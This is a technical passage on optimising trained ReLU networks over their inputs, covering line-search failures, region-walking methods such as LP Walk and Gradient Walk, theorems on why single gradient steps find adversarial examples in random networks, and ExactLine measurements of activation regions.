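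At the starting point $(16,9)$, the gradient is $(12,12)$. The lowest point along the descent line is $(4.48,-2.52)$, which is the starting point scaled by 0.28 with the sign of $y$ reversed. The gradient there is $(12,-12)$, so the next step mirrors the first. As the steps continue, the points approach the origin and the value shrinks from 300 to 84 to 23.5 and on towards zero. The origin is not a minimum, since moving left from it lowers the function at a rate of 9. A step against the average of the two alternating gradients, $(12,0)$, would go left, but the method never combines them.

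*A nonsmooth nonconvex descent algorithm* (2019) uses a version with a finite minimum, made by subtracting $x^9$ where $x\le0$. Its only minimiser is $(-1,0)$, with value $-8$, but steepest descent still often ends at $(0,0)$.

Wolfe's function has a curved part, which a ReLU network lacks, and the failure requires an exact line search, which takes too much computation with many variables. So Asl and Overton studied the piecewise-linear function $a|x_1|+x_2+\dots+x_n$ with the kind of line search people use in practice. For $a=10$ and two inputs, this function is the valley above with $x_2$ reversed. Their search accepts only steps that meet two conditions. The Armijo condition requires the objective to fall by at least a fraction $c_1$ of the decrease predicted by the linear approximation, which rules out steps that are too long. The Wolfe condition requires the descent to be less steep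 at the end of the step than at the start, which rules out steps that are too short. On this function, only a step that crosses the valley floor can meet the Wolfe condition.

They proved that if $c_1(a^2+n-1)>n-1$, the method converges to a point on the floor from any start off the floor, although the function has no lower bound. In the valley example this happens for every $c_1$ above $1/101$. Let $S$ be the sum of all step sizes. The linear predictions add up to a fall of $101S$, so the Armijo condition demands a real fall of at least $101c_1S$. But movement along the floor can supply only $S$, and the initial height above the floor another 0.5. Hence

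$$S\le\frac{0.5}{101c_1-1}.$$

With $c_1=0.1$ this is about 0.055, and $x_2$ can never get further than that. If a search starts at step size 1 and halves it until both conditions hold, it accepts 1/128, 1/256, 1/512, 1/1024 and then 1/8192, and $x_2$ settles near 0.015. Each of these steps lowers the objective. The fixed step of 0.02 raises it every other time but still gets much further.

A smaller $c_1$ can help. In Asl and Overton's trials, with 5,000 random starts per setting, the method always failed when the inequality held. When it did not hold, the outcome near the threshold depended on the start in a complicated way, and there were no failures well below it. Their guarantee that the halving search succeeds with two inputs requires $a<\sqrt2$, so it does not cover a valley as steep as the one in the example. If the search always took the longest step that the Armijo condition allows,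 any $c_1$ up to $1/101$ would be small enough.

Another experiment used a harder piecewise-linear function with 100 inputs and a minimum value of zero. BFGS, which uses the changes between successive gradients to correct its direction, typically reached values of about $10^{-12}$ in about 5,000 function evaluations. Gradient and subgradient descent did not get below 0.1. But BFGS maintains a matrix whose number of entries is the square of the number of inputs, or about 23 billion for an image of 150,528 values.

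### Why the gradient does not show where the optimum is

The gradient of a smooth function shrinks near a minimum, so a small gradient is a sensible reason to stop. In a piecewise-linear objective, the gradient is constant within each region, so it need not shrink near a minimum. In the valley, its length is about 10.05 at every point off the floor, however close. A zero gradient is not a reliable reason to stop either. The one-input network of the first section has slope zero between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, so gradient ascent on its output from $x=0.25$ stops immediately, at the network's lowest value.

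Some methods add random noise when progress stops. Perturbed gradient descent, designed for smooth functions, does this when the gradient is small, because a small gradient is meant to indicate a saddle point. Yu and Gao observe that in a ReLU network, the method adds noise wherever the current region is nearly flat, whether or not a saddle point is close. Confirming a local optimum at a corner requires comparing the regions that meet there.

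A local optimum may be far from the global one. Yu and Gao call the global problem "clearly NP-hard", which means roughly that no known method solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. They point to the exponential number of activation patterns, but having many patterns doesn't by itself make a problem NP-hard. A network with one hidden layer and only positive output weights can have many regions, yet it is convex, and minimising it over a box is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently.

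A short construction does prove the claim. Take whole numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and ask whether they can form two groups with equal sums, a problem known to be NP-complete. Let

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|-\Bigl|\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_ix_i\Bigr|,\qquad -1\le x_i\le1.$$

Since $|u|=\max(0,u)+\max(0,-u)$, this is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of $2n+2$ units. It reaches the value $n$ only if every $x_i$ is 1 or $-1$ and the signed sum of the numbers is zero. Such an $x$ corresponds exactly to a split of the numbers into two groups with equal sums. A method that always found the maximum would therefore determine whether any given list of numbers has such a split.

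Exact solvers attack the global problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a switch $s$ that is 0 or 1. If its pre-activation $z$ lies between known bounds $\ell<0$ and $u>0$, the constraints

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le z-\ell(1-s),\qquad h\le us$$

force $h=z$ when $s=1$ and $h=0$ when $s=0$. Once all switches are fixed, only a linear program over one activation region remains. The solver searches over the switches and discards groups of patterns by solving relaxed problems in which $s$ may take any value between 0 and 1. Loose bounds make these relaxations weak. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, point out that the simplest way of computing the bounds typically makes them grow exponentially with depth. Deep and large networks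 remain hard for this approach, according to Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks*. They could speed up the solution by a factor of ten to ten thousand by removing weights or units, at some cost in accuracy, since the smaller network is no longer the same function.

### Too short to escape, or on the wrong side

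Yu and Gao give two further ways for the input gradient to mislead a search. In one, gradient steps settle around a local optimum because they are too short to leave the group of regions that meet there. Take

$$h(x)=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)-4\max(0,x-1),$$

which has a local minimum at 0, rises to 1 at $x=1$ and then falls without limit. From $x=-0.05$, any fixed step size between 0.05 and 1.05 makes the input jump to the other side of zero and back for ever. A step size of 1.2 carries it to 1.15, beyond the ridge, and the descent continues from there. In the steep valley, though, a step size of 1.2 would leave the run bouncing at an average height of 60 above the floor. This supports Yu and Gao's remark that longer steps are never a robust remedy, at least when one fixed step size has to serve the whole landscape.

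The other failure, which the last section mentioned, occurs on a boundary from which both sides lead down. In

$$q(x)=\max(0,x+5)-5\max(0,x),$$

the point $x=0$ is a ridge of height 5. To the left the function falls at rate 1 until it levels off at zero. To the right it falls at rate 4 without limit. On the ridge the software returns a slope of 1, and descent goes left, to the plateau. The same happens from $x=-0.01$, where the gradient is perfectly correct. A shorter step would not help, because the linear prediction for the move to the left is exact. The gradient simply contains nothing about the unit that is about to switch on.

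### Searching one region after another

A linear program finds the best point of an entire region in one solve, while gradient descent moves toward it slowly. In the valley with the limit $x_2\le10$, a single linear program over the region to the right of the floor returns $(0,10)$, the global optimum. Several search methods build on this to look for good solutions in limited time, without the guarantee of an exact solver.

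Perakis and Tsiourvas (2022), in *Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling*, start from a random input, find its activation pattern and solve the linear program for that region. The solution is usually a corner, where some units have pre-activation zero. Their enhanced method lets only those units switch on or off and solves the resulting small mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which finds the best point in all the regions that meet at the corner. It repeats this until no neighbouring region contains a better point, so the final solution is a local optimum. The search can then start again from another random input. Tong and colleagues later named this method MILP Walk.

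Perakis and Tsiourvas maximised the outputs of random networks with one or two layers of 100 units and 5 to 1,000 inputs, allowing each method an hour. With two layers and 200 inputs, the version of their method that only samples regions and solves each one reached 1.84, while the enhanced version, which also moves between regions, reached 2.57. With two layers and 1,000 inputs, the values were 6.18 and 7.50. With a single layer and 1,000 inputs, the difference was small, 4.41 against 4.55. On the two-layer networks with more than ten inputs, the enhanced version also beat the best of four exact formulations by between 4 and 23 per cent.

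The small MILPs grow with the network and eventually become slow to solve. *Taking a Relaxing Walk* (Tong and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with linear programs, in a method later named LP Walk. Starting from $x^0$, the method finds the best point $x^1$ in the current region, then continues in the same direction by one hundredth of the distance just covered, which normally puts it inside the next region. It solves another linear program there and stops if the new region offers no improvement. An extra step that is too long can skip a small region, while rounding can cancel one that is too short. The method relies on the objective continuing to improve just past the boundary, because gradients usually change little between adjacent regions, according to earlier work cited in the paper. Since it tries only one neighbour, it can stop where MILP Walk would have continued.

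LP Walk more than made up for this because each move took less computation. After an hour, its result was at least 1 per cent better than MILP Walk's in 64.4 per cent of cases and at least 1 per cent worse in 12.2 per cent, on random networks with 10 to 1,000 inputs, one to three layers and 100 or 500 units per layer. With 100 inputs and one layer of 500 units, LP Walk completed 80 local searches on average, while MILP Walk completed 4.4. LP Walk also beat Gurobi, a commercial exact solver, by at least 1 per cent in 55.1 per cent of cases and lost by that margin in 12.4 per cent.

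The same paper includes a test on a trained network with two layers of 500 units that classifies handwritten digits. For 50 images, LP Walk and Gurobi each had an hour to raise a rival class's score above that of the predicted class, with the changes to all pixels adding up to at most 5. LP Walk did better by at least 1 per cent for 68 per cent of the images, and Gurobi did so for 30 per cent. For 10 per cent of the images, only LP Walk found an adversarial example.

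### Gradient Walk

By December 2025 Tong and colleagues had dropped the linear programs as well. Their Gradient Walk takes ordinary gradient steps within a box, projects the point back when a step leaves the box, and records the best point so far. The size of the gradient doesn't indicate whether a point is optimal, so the method restarts from a random perturbation of the best point after a set number of negligible improvements.

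A second version also takes the regions into account. With step size $\gamma$, a gradient step covers the distance $\gamma\|\nabla f(x)\|$. The ratio test gives $u$, the step size at which the first unit switches. If nearby regions are about as wide as this one, the step passes through roughly

$$v=\lceil\gamma/u\rceil$$

regions. When this number is below a threshold $V$, the method replaces the step with a longer one in the same direction. Tong and colleagues set $V=1/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ and give the replacement the length $u$. With these choices the rule reduces to something simple: each step has length $\gamma\|\nabla f(x)\|$ or $u$, whichever is larger, before projection.

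Suppose the gradient has length 0.001, $\gamma=1$ and $u=5$. The nearest boundary along the gradient is then 0.005 away, so the plain step of length 0.001 would stay well inside the region. The rule, which never shortens a step, lengthens this one to 5, enough to cross about a thousand regions of width 0.005.

Tong and colleagues compared both versions with LP Walk and with plain projected gradient ascent, the maximising counterpart of projected descent. The networks had random weights, with 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs, 2, 4, 6 or 8 hidden layers, and 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units per layer. They tested 20 networks for each of the 36 combinations and gave each method two hours per network. They had tuned the settings of the gradient methods on five other networks for each combination.

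Both versions of Gradient Walk did better than plain gradient ascent overall, though the gap narrowed at the largest width. The region-aware version did about as well as the simpler one with 10 inputs and clearly better with 100 and 1,000. It was worse on networks with two hidden layers and best on those with six and eight. LP Walk did best on the networks with the smallest depths and widths, and it improved relative to the others as the run went on. Each of its steps is slow but achieves more. A gradient step needs only some matrix multiplications, about twice as many with the ratio test, whereas a linear program can require a great deal of computation as the number of inputs grows.

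So longer steps, which cross more regions, helped most on the networks that tend to have the most regions. If leaving the current region were harmful in itself, the opposite should have happened. But the task was to find a high value anywhere in a box, and a bad step wastes only the time it takes because the method records the best point so far. An attack that must stay close to one image has less room for such steps.

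Another, simpler explanation for the gain on deep networks is that their gradients shrink with depth, so a plain step hardly moves the input, and the rule restores a useful length. That length depends on the scale of the output as much as on the regions. Dividing the output by ten leaves the regions and optima unchanged but makes $u$, and therefore the replacement step, ten times longer.

Tuning may also account for some of the gain. The preliminary search tried step sizes of at most 5. In a separate case study of a network with 1,000 inputs and six layers of 1,000 units, Tong and colleagues found that the simpler version did not converge well with step sizes of 5 or 50, while the region-aware version did well with small step sizes. The main comparison may therefore have limited the simpler version to steps that were too short on deep networks. Both versions did worse at 50,000 because neither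 can shorten steps that are too long.

Tong and colleagues expect gradients to shrink because all weights lie between $-1$ and 1, but that range alone does not ensure it. Yu and Gao drew weights uniformly from the same range, and their networks with three hidden layers of 500 units produced outputs in the tens of thousands for inputs between $-1$ and 1. Whether gradients shrink depends on how large the weights typically are relative to the width of the layers.

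The Gradient Walk study used only untrained networks. Tong and colleagues regard random functions as more representative than networks fitted to a few particular functions, and using them also keeps the results comparable with the earlier walks. But the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that the training procedure can greatly affect how well optimisation methods perform on the trained network. For a classifier with large gradients, the lengthening rule would rarely apply. In the valley example, where the gradient has length 10.05 and the first unit switches at 0.005, the rule would leave every step size above 0.0005 unchanged, including the 0.02 that zigzags.

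## Theorems on why one gradient step can still succeed

A gradient step can cross many activation boundaries and still descend if the gradient changes little along the way. Several theorems show that this is normal in networks with random weights. They support an older explanation of adversarial examples, that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

### The linear explanation

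*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) argues that adversarial examples are caused primarily by the near-linear behaviour of networks, because a linear function of many inputs can change a lot when every input changes a little. Early explanations had blamed nonlinearity and overfitting.

Suppose a linear function of an image with 150,528 values has weights that all have the same size $m$. Moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the function changes it by $150{,}528\,m\varepsilon$. Moving each value up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random typically changes it by only about $\sqrt{150{,}528}\,m\varepsilon\approx388\,m\varepsilon$, because most of the changes cancel. A network can therefore be robust to random noise but vulnerable to a chosen perturbation of the same size.

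*Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2023) gives the Euclidean version. With inputs scaled so that a typical coordinate has size 1, an input with $d$ coordinates has length $\sqrt d$. For most such inputs, a linear function $b\cdot x$ has magnitude about $\|b\|$. A step of length 1 along $b$ changes its value by exactly $\|b\|$, which is often enough to reverse its sign. For the image above, this step is about 0.25% of the input's length.

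Goodfellow and colleagues noted that designers had made ReLUs behave very linearly to make networks easier to train. They introduced FGSM to test whether this linearity explains adversarial examples. In one experiment in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several affine functions, misclassified 89.4 per cent of the FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

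The linear explanation also accounts for why adversarial examples are easy to find. A rival argument uses only geometry. If each class covers a fixed share of a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point on the sphere lies close to the border between classes. Montanari and Wu point out that this explains why adversarial examples are common but not why a single gradient step finds them.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) rejects the linear explanation because adversarial images seemed to lie many activation regions away from the originals. That finding contradicts the idea that one affine map describes the network over the whole distance, but the maps along the way could still be similar. The theorems are about how much those maps differ.

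### Three scales

Most of the theorems concern networks with normally distributed random weights. The simplest case has one hidden layer of $k$ units and no biases (the literature calls it a two-layer network, because it counts the output):

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i\max(0,w_i\cdot x).$$

Each $w_i$ has independent normal entries with variance $1/d$, each $a_i$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has length $\sqrt d$. Each pre-activation is then standard normal, so about half the units are active. In a wide network the output is approximately normal with variance $1/2$, and the gradient has length close to $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$. The classifier predicts the sign of the output. If the network were linear, the nearest input with the opposite sign would be at distance $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, which is 0.8 on average whatever the dimension.

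Bubeck and colleagues distinguish three scales around such an input. The macroscopic scale covers displacements comparable to the input's length, $\sqrt d$, over which the function may be very complicated. The mesoscopic scale covers displacements much shorter than $\sqrt d$, and the microscopic scale covers those much shorter than 1. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) instead defines the microscopic scale as the one on which no ReLU switches, and the mesoscopic scale as the typical distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example.

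In a network with 10,000 inputs and a million hidden units, the input vector has length 100 and adversarial examples lie at a distance of around 1. A typical gradient step crosses its first activation boundary after a distance of about 0.0003, by the estimate below. An attack must therefore move the input thousands of times further than the distance over which the current affine map is guaranteed to hold.

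The network is nearly linear at the mesoscopic scale if

$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x+\delta)\|\ll\|\nabla f(x)\|$$

for every displacement $\delta$ much shorter than $\sqrt d$. Under this condition the linearisation error is small compared with the predicted change, by the bound given earlier for gradient steps.

### From many small steps to one

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first of these results in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. They assume random normal weights, a fixed number of layers, and widths that shrink so sharply that the ratio of each layer's width to the previous one's tends to zero as the input dimension $d$ grows. For any fixed non-zero input $x$, with probability approaching 1, gradient flow reverses the sign of the output within a distance of $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent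 as the step size goes to zero, and the result also holds for gradient descent with sufficiently small steps.

The proof for gradient flow shows that the gradient can't become short anywhere in a ball around the input, even if the network isn't nearly linear there. Moving within the ball changes each layer's input only slightly, so most of the clearly active units stay active. Each layer is so much narrower than the one before it that any constant fraction of its units is enough to keep the gradient above a fixed length. A path that follows the gradient therefore descends at a minimum rate until the output changes sign. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a single long step succeeds, because the gradient's direction may change along the way and only gradient flow would adjust to it.

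Bubeck and colleagues showed that one step suffices for the network with one hidden layer. The step is $\eta\nabla f(x)$, with the sign of $\eta$ chosen to push the output towards zero and its size fixed in advance. Let $\gamma$ be the permitted probability of failure. The theorem for ReLU units requires

$$k\ge C_1d\log^2 d,\qquad \frac{d}{\log d}\ge C_2\log^4(k)\log(1/\gamma),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The step then reverses the sign with probability at least $1-\gamma$, and its length is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}$. The hidden layer thus has to be wider than the input but not exponentially wide. A companion theorem for smooth activations has no requirement that the layer be wider than the input.

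The first condition comes from the jumps in the ReLU's slope. The proof bounds the change in the gradient for all displacements in a ball by checking a finite grid of displacements and then bounding how much the gradient can change between grid points. With high probability, at most $4d$ units switch on or off within any one gap. Any $4d$ units together contribute at most about $\sqrt{d/k}$ to the gradient, up to logarithmic factors, and this is small only if $k$ is much larger than $d$.

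### Why the errors nearly cancel

A rough calculation shows why so many crossings do so little harm. For $d=10{,}000$, $k=1{,}000{,}000$ and a downhill gradient step of length 1, the linear prediction is a fall of 0.71.

The step changes a typical pre-activation by about $1/\sqrt d=0.01$, while the pre-activations themselves have a typical size of 1. Only units that start very close to zero can switch. For a normally distributed weight vector, the probability that its boundary separates two given inputs is the angle between the inputs divided by $\pi$. Here this is about

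$$\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt d}\approx0.32\text{ per cent},$$

or 3,200 units. The gradient depends on the weights, so the formula is only approximate for a gradient step, but the dependence is weak at this width. Bubeck and colleagues prove an upper bound of $\sqrt{2\log(d)/d}+1/d$ for a fixed displacement of length 1, which comes to 4.3 per cent. The estimate is well within it.

A switched unit contributes its output weight times the size of its pre-activation after the step, as derived earlier. On average the switched units end only about 0.006 beyond zero, and each output weight is $1/1{,}000$ or $-1/1{,}000$. If every contribution had the same sign, the total error would be

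$$3{,}200\cdot0.006\cdot0.001\approx0.02.$$

With independent random signs, the typical total is only about 0.0005.

The signs are not quite independent of the crossings, though, because of the slight tendency towards harmful crossings described earlier. An approximation in Montanari and Wu's proof gives the size of the remaining error. For ReLU units, it makes the true change in the output proportional to the share of units active both before and after the step, whereas the linear prediction uses the share active before the step, which is one half. In total, 0.32 per cent of units switch, and about half of those switch off, so the share active both before and after is about 0.16 percentage points below one half. The true fall is therefore about 0.32 per cent smaller than predicted, or 0.0023 out of 0.71.

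This remainder shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ as the dimension grows and does not depend on the width:

| Hidden units | Units that switch | Error if all signs agreed | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 3,200 | 0.02 | 0.0023 ± 0.0005 |
| $10^8$ | 320,000 | 0.2 | 0.0023 ± 0.0005 |
| $10^{10}$ | 32 million | 2 | 0.0023 ± 0.0005 |

In the first row, the error would be tolerable even without cancellation, because each unit crosses its boundary by so little. In the last row, the error without cancellation would be nearly three times the predicted fall, so the mixed signs are essential. A network with ten thousand times as many crossings has the same error.

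The gradient changes more than the output does. The 3,200 switched units change the gradient by about 0.056, or 8 per cent of its length, but most of that change is perpendicular to the step and does not affect the output.

These figures are much more favourable than what Bubeck and colleagues prove for a network of this size. With the constants from their proof, the bound on the change in the gradient is about 86, whereas the gradient itself has length 0.71. The bound falls below the gradient's length only for inputs with more than $10^{20}$ dimensions, far more than any real network takes, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover real networks.

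The experiments used networks of ordinary size. For each random network and input, they measured the smallest step along the gradient that reversed the sign of the output, with $|\eta|$ limited to 20. With one hidden layer and with $d$ and $k$ above 50, the search succeeded for all 10,000 samples in each setting, and the average step size was roughly constant in both $d$ and $k$. When $d$ is small, the limit allows steps longer than the input itself, but because the average step size stays roughly constant, the steps become small relative to the input as $d$ grows.

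Bubeck and colleagues also note that a step along $\sum_i a_iw_i$ would work in place of the gradient. This direction does not depend on the activation pattern, so it is the same for every input. It works because $\max(0,u)=u/2+|u|/2$. The $u/2$ terms add up to a linear function over the whole input space, with a gradient of length 0.5, while the $|u|/2$ terms contribute almost no slope in this direction because their signs are mixed. A step along the shared direction therefore has to be about 1.4 times as long as a gradient step to have the same effect.

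### Deeper networks and other activations

In a deeper network, the errors of successive layers could build up. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that they remain small if the depth is fixed and the layers are wide enough. With $\ell$ hidden layers and failure probability $\delta$, the narrowest width, counting the input, must satisfy

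$$d_{\min}\ge c_1(\log d_{\max})^{c_2}\log(1/\delta),$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest width. A single step along the gradient then reverses the sign of the output and makes it at least as large as before. The length of the step relative to the input is at most $c_3\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/d}$. Widths no longer need to shrink, and the theorem also covers a single hidden layer about as wide as the input, a case that the two earlier results had left open.

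The proof splits the change in the gradient into one term per layer. Each term is the product of three factors: the slope from the input to the layer, the switches in that layer, and the slope from the layer to the output. To bound a term for all displacements in a ball, the proof again uses a grid, placed at the narrowest layer before that term's layer. The image of the ball has the fewest dimensions there, so the grid needs the fewest points.

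All three constants grow with depth, the last one exponentially. The proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least $(C\ell\log d_{\max})^{240\ell}\log(1/\delta)$ units. Even with $C=1$ and one hidden layer, this requires a width of roughly $10^{780}$. For real depths, experiments provide better evidence. Bubeck and colleagues repeated their search with up to six hidden layers and again reached a success rate of 100 per cent, although deeper networks seemed to require larger $d$ and $k$.

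Theorems of this kind can also allow only limited depth. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if depth grows polynomially with the input dimension, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, which rules out adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu object that this case is special because the network gives the same answer for every input. If the network were adjusted so that each answer covered a fixed share of inputs, adversarial examples would exist by the geometric argument. But the function becomes rougher with depth, and they expect a single gradient step would be less likely to find these examples. Region crossings might therefore defeat one-step attacks on very deep networks even when the weights are random, but nobody has proved or disproved this.

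Montanari and Wu's theorems remove the upper limit on width. They cover networks with any fixed number of hidden layers and a broad class of activations that includes the ReLU. They show that exponentially wide networks are not more robust, a possibility that previous results had left open.

The proof now shows that the network is nearly linear only along the gradient at $x$, rather than in a whole neighbourhood, and a single step requires nothing more. This is hard to prove because the gradient and the function depend on the same weights. Montanari and Wu handle this dependence by fixing the pre-activations at $x$, which determines the activation pattern but fixes only the component of each weight vector along $x$. The remaining components are still random and independent, so the joint distribution of the outputs before and after the step can be computed directly.

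For one hidden layer of ReLUs, their limit for the rate at which a step of length $R$ reverses the sign is the probability that a standard normal variable lies between $-R$ and $R$. This is 68 per cent for length 1, 95 per cent for length 2 and 99.7 per cent for length 3. With 10,000 input coordinates, a step of length 3 is only 3 per cent of the input's length.

### Training on data in a subspace

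Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) stress in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that trained weights are not random, but training can leave part of the initial randomness in place. Each update of a first-layer weight vector adds a combination of training inputs, so if all the inputs lie in a linear subspace, the component of the vector orthogonal to that subspace never changes.

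They use this to prove that small adversarial perturbations exist in networks with one hidden layer of plain ReLUs, trained on such data with the output weights held fixed. Their perturbation sums over all hidden units, whereas the gradient sums over only those active at the input. They avoided the gradient because they could not guarantee that inactive units would stay inactive during a gradient step. For an input with positive output, they choose the signs in the sum so that the step lowers the pre-activation of every unit with a positive output weight and raises that of every unit with a negative one. Crossing into another activation region therefore cannot push the output the wrong way. If enough units with negative output weights are active at the input, their contribution is sufficient to reverse the output's sign.

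The theorem requires the data to leave many dimensions unused, at least $32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$ for a network with $m$ hidden units and $d$ inputs. For 100 hidden units and 150,528 inputs, this is about 67,000.

The 2024 paper by Melamed and colleagues does prove near-linearity for a trained network with one hidden layer, but only in directions orthogonal to the data and not for the plain ReLU. The activation must have a slope of at least some $\beta>0$ everywhere, and that slope may change at a rate of at most $L$. A smoothed version of the leaky ReLU qualifies. Let $n$ be the number of dimensions orthogonal to the data. For every orthogonal displacement of length up to $R$, the orthogonal part of the gradient changes by at most

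$$20LR\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, while its length is at least roughly $\beta$.

With $m=1{,}000$, $n=150{,}000$, $\delta=0.01$ and $L=R=1$, the bound is about 0.27, which is useful if $\beta$ is well above that. But $L=1$ describes a very gently rounded unit, whose slope changes over a range comparable to a typical pre-activation. With a corner ten times sharper, the bound is 2.7, more than the gradient's guaranteed length for any slope up to 1. A plain ReLU has an infinitely sharp corner and a slope of zero when inactive, so it violates both assumptions. This proof does not use the cancellation that makes sharp corners harmless in the random-network proofs.

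Real data also lie only approximately in a subspace. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi report that 86 of 784 dimensions capture 90 per cent of the variance in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 98 of 3,072 do so in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The remaining 10 per cent would still move the weights in the other directions during training.

Daniely and Schacham tested networks trained to distinguish odd from even digits, with 2 to 8 layers and 100 neurons per hidden layer. They scaled the images to length 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units, which is consistent with the $\|x\|/\sqrt d=1$ that their theorem suggests up to logarithmic factors. Because gradient descent took many steps, the experiment doesn't test whether one step would have been enough. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks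 remain nearly linear, which the measurements in the next section address.

### Fixed limits, later steps and adversarial training

In the theorems, the step length depends on the network, whereas a robustness test fixes a limit in advance and checks whether an adversarial example exists within it. In such a test, a small linearisation error matters only for inputs whose outputs are close in size to the largest change the step can produce. In the example with 10,000 inputs and a limit of 1, the linear prediction would wrongly indicate success for about 0.15 per cent of inputs, those whose outputs fall between the predicted change and the true one.

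These theorems use plain gradient steps under a Euclidean limit, while FGSM uses the sign of each gradient coordinate. In a random network the coordinates of the gradient are approximately normal, so a sign step has about 80 per cent of the predicted effect of a gradient step of the same Euclidean length (a factor of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$). The results that establish near-linearity in a whole neighbourhood also cover sign steps because they hold for every direction, but Montanari and Wu's result does not.

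Whether a theorem proves near-linearity in a whole neighbourhood or only along a single line also matters for the later steps of PGD. All the theorems start from an input chosen independently of the weights, but after one gradient step the new input depends on them. If the whole neighbourhood is nearly linear, the gradient at the new point is almost the same as at the old one, so later steps mostly move the input further in the same direction. Near-linearity along a single line does not guarantee this. Neither kind of theorem describes a network in which the second gradient differs substantially from the first.

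Bubeck and colleagues note that Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to make networks somewhat robust to one-step attacks. Madry and colleagues later found that those networks still fail against attacks with many steps. Adversarial examples are still within reach, but a single gradient from the starting point no longer leads to them. Bubeck and colleagues say that explaining this theoretically remains a challenge.

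## Measurements of regions and slopes in trained networks

The theorems don't establish whether a trained network stays nearly linear between an image and its adversarial copy. Two relevant quantities are the number of activation region boundaries that the line between the two images crosses and how much the gradient changes along that line. Researchers have measured both, but on different networks, and their results seem to conflict.

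### Finding every boundary on a line

Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur, in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, describe an algorithm called ExactLine. It takes a line segment in the input space and finds every point on it at which the network's affine map changes. It works through the network layer by layer:

1. The weights and biases of a layer map a straight segment to another straight segment, so they add no break points.
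2. Along that segment, the pre-activation of unit $i$ changes at a constant rate from $q_i$ at the start to $r_i$ at the end. It reaches zero at the fraction $\alpha_i=-q_i/(r_i-q_i)$ of the way. The algorithm keeps the fractions between 0 and 1 and sorts them.
3. These break points divide the segment into pieces, and the layer's output is affine on each piece. The algorithm then treats each piece as a new straight segment for the next layer.
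4. Affine maps preserve ratios along a line. A break point 40 per cent of the way along a piece in a hidden layer therefore lies 40 per cent of the way along the same piece in the input space.

The one-input network of the first section, with $h_c=\max(0,4h_a+2h_b-3)$, is piecewise linear along the segment from $x=0.75$ to $x=-1.25$. The pre-activation of unit a goes from 0.75 to $-1.25$ and reaches zero at $x=0$, 0.375 of the way along. That of unit b goes from 0.25 to 2.25 and never reaches zero. The first layer therefore divides the segment into two pieces. On the piece from 0.75 to 0, the pre-activation of unit c falls from 0.5 to $-1$ and reaches zero at $x=0.5$. On the piece from 0 to $-1.25$, it rises from $-1$ to 1.5 and reaches zero at $x=-0.5$. The two switches of unit c bring the total to four pieces. The ratio-test shortcut of Tong and colleagues missed both of these switches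 on the same step.

The pieces also yield the linearisation error. If piece $r$ has length $\ell_r$ and the objective changes at rate $s_r$ along it, the error over the whole segment is

$$\sum_r \ell_r\,(s_r-s_1).$$

In the example, the lengths are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, and the rates are $-2$, 0, 0 and 2. The sum is $0+1+1+3=5$, the same error as before. The break point at $x=0$ adds a piece without changing the error, because the rate is zero on both sides of it.

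A ReLU layer with $d$ units can cut each piece of the segment into at most $d+1$ new ones, so $l$ such layers produce at most $(d+1)^l$ pieces. Real counts are far lower because most units keep their state along the whole segment. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ExactLine often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. It takes over an hour on large networks that classify ImageNet photographs. Those networks contain very large max-pooling layers, which output the highest number in each small window and so add more break points.

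An exact list matters because evenly spaced samples can miss a piece. In a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" advice that samples along the same line had missed, inside a longer stretch of "weak left".

### How many boundaries lie on the way

Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from test images to FGSM-perturbed copies that the network misclassified, and divided the number of pieces on each line by its length. They did the same with random perturbations of equal size. They tested networks trained normally, adversarially with PGD, and with DiffAI, which trains on guaranteed bounds for whole sets of inputs. The table gives medians.

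| Dataset | Training | Pieces towards FGSM copy ÷ pieces towards random copy | Pieces in normal network ÷ pieces in this one (FGSM lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 1.36 | – |
| MNIST | PGD | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | DiffAI | 0.98 | 3.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 1.78 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 1.84 | 1.48 |
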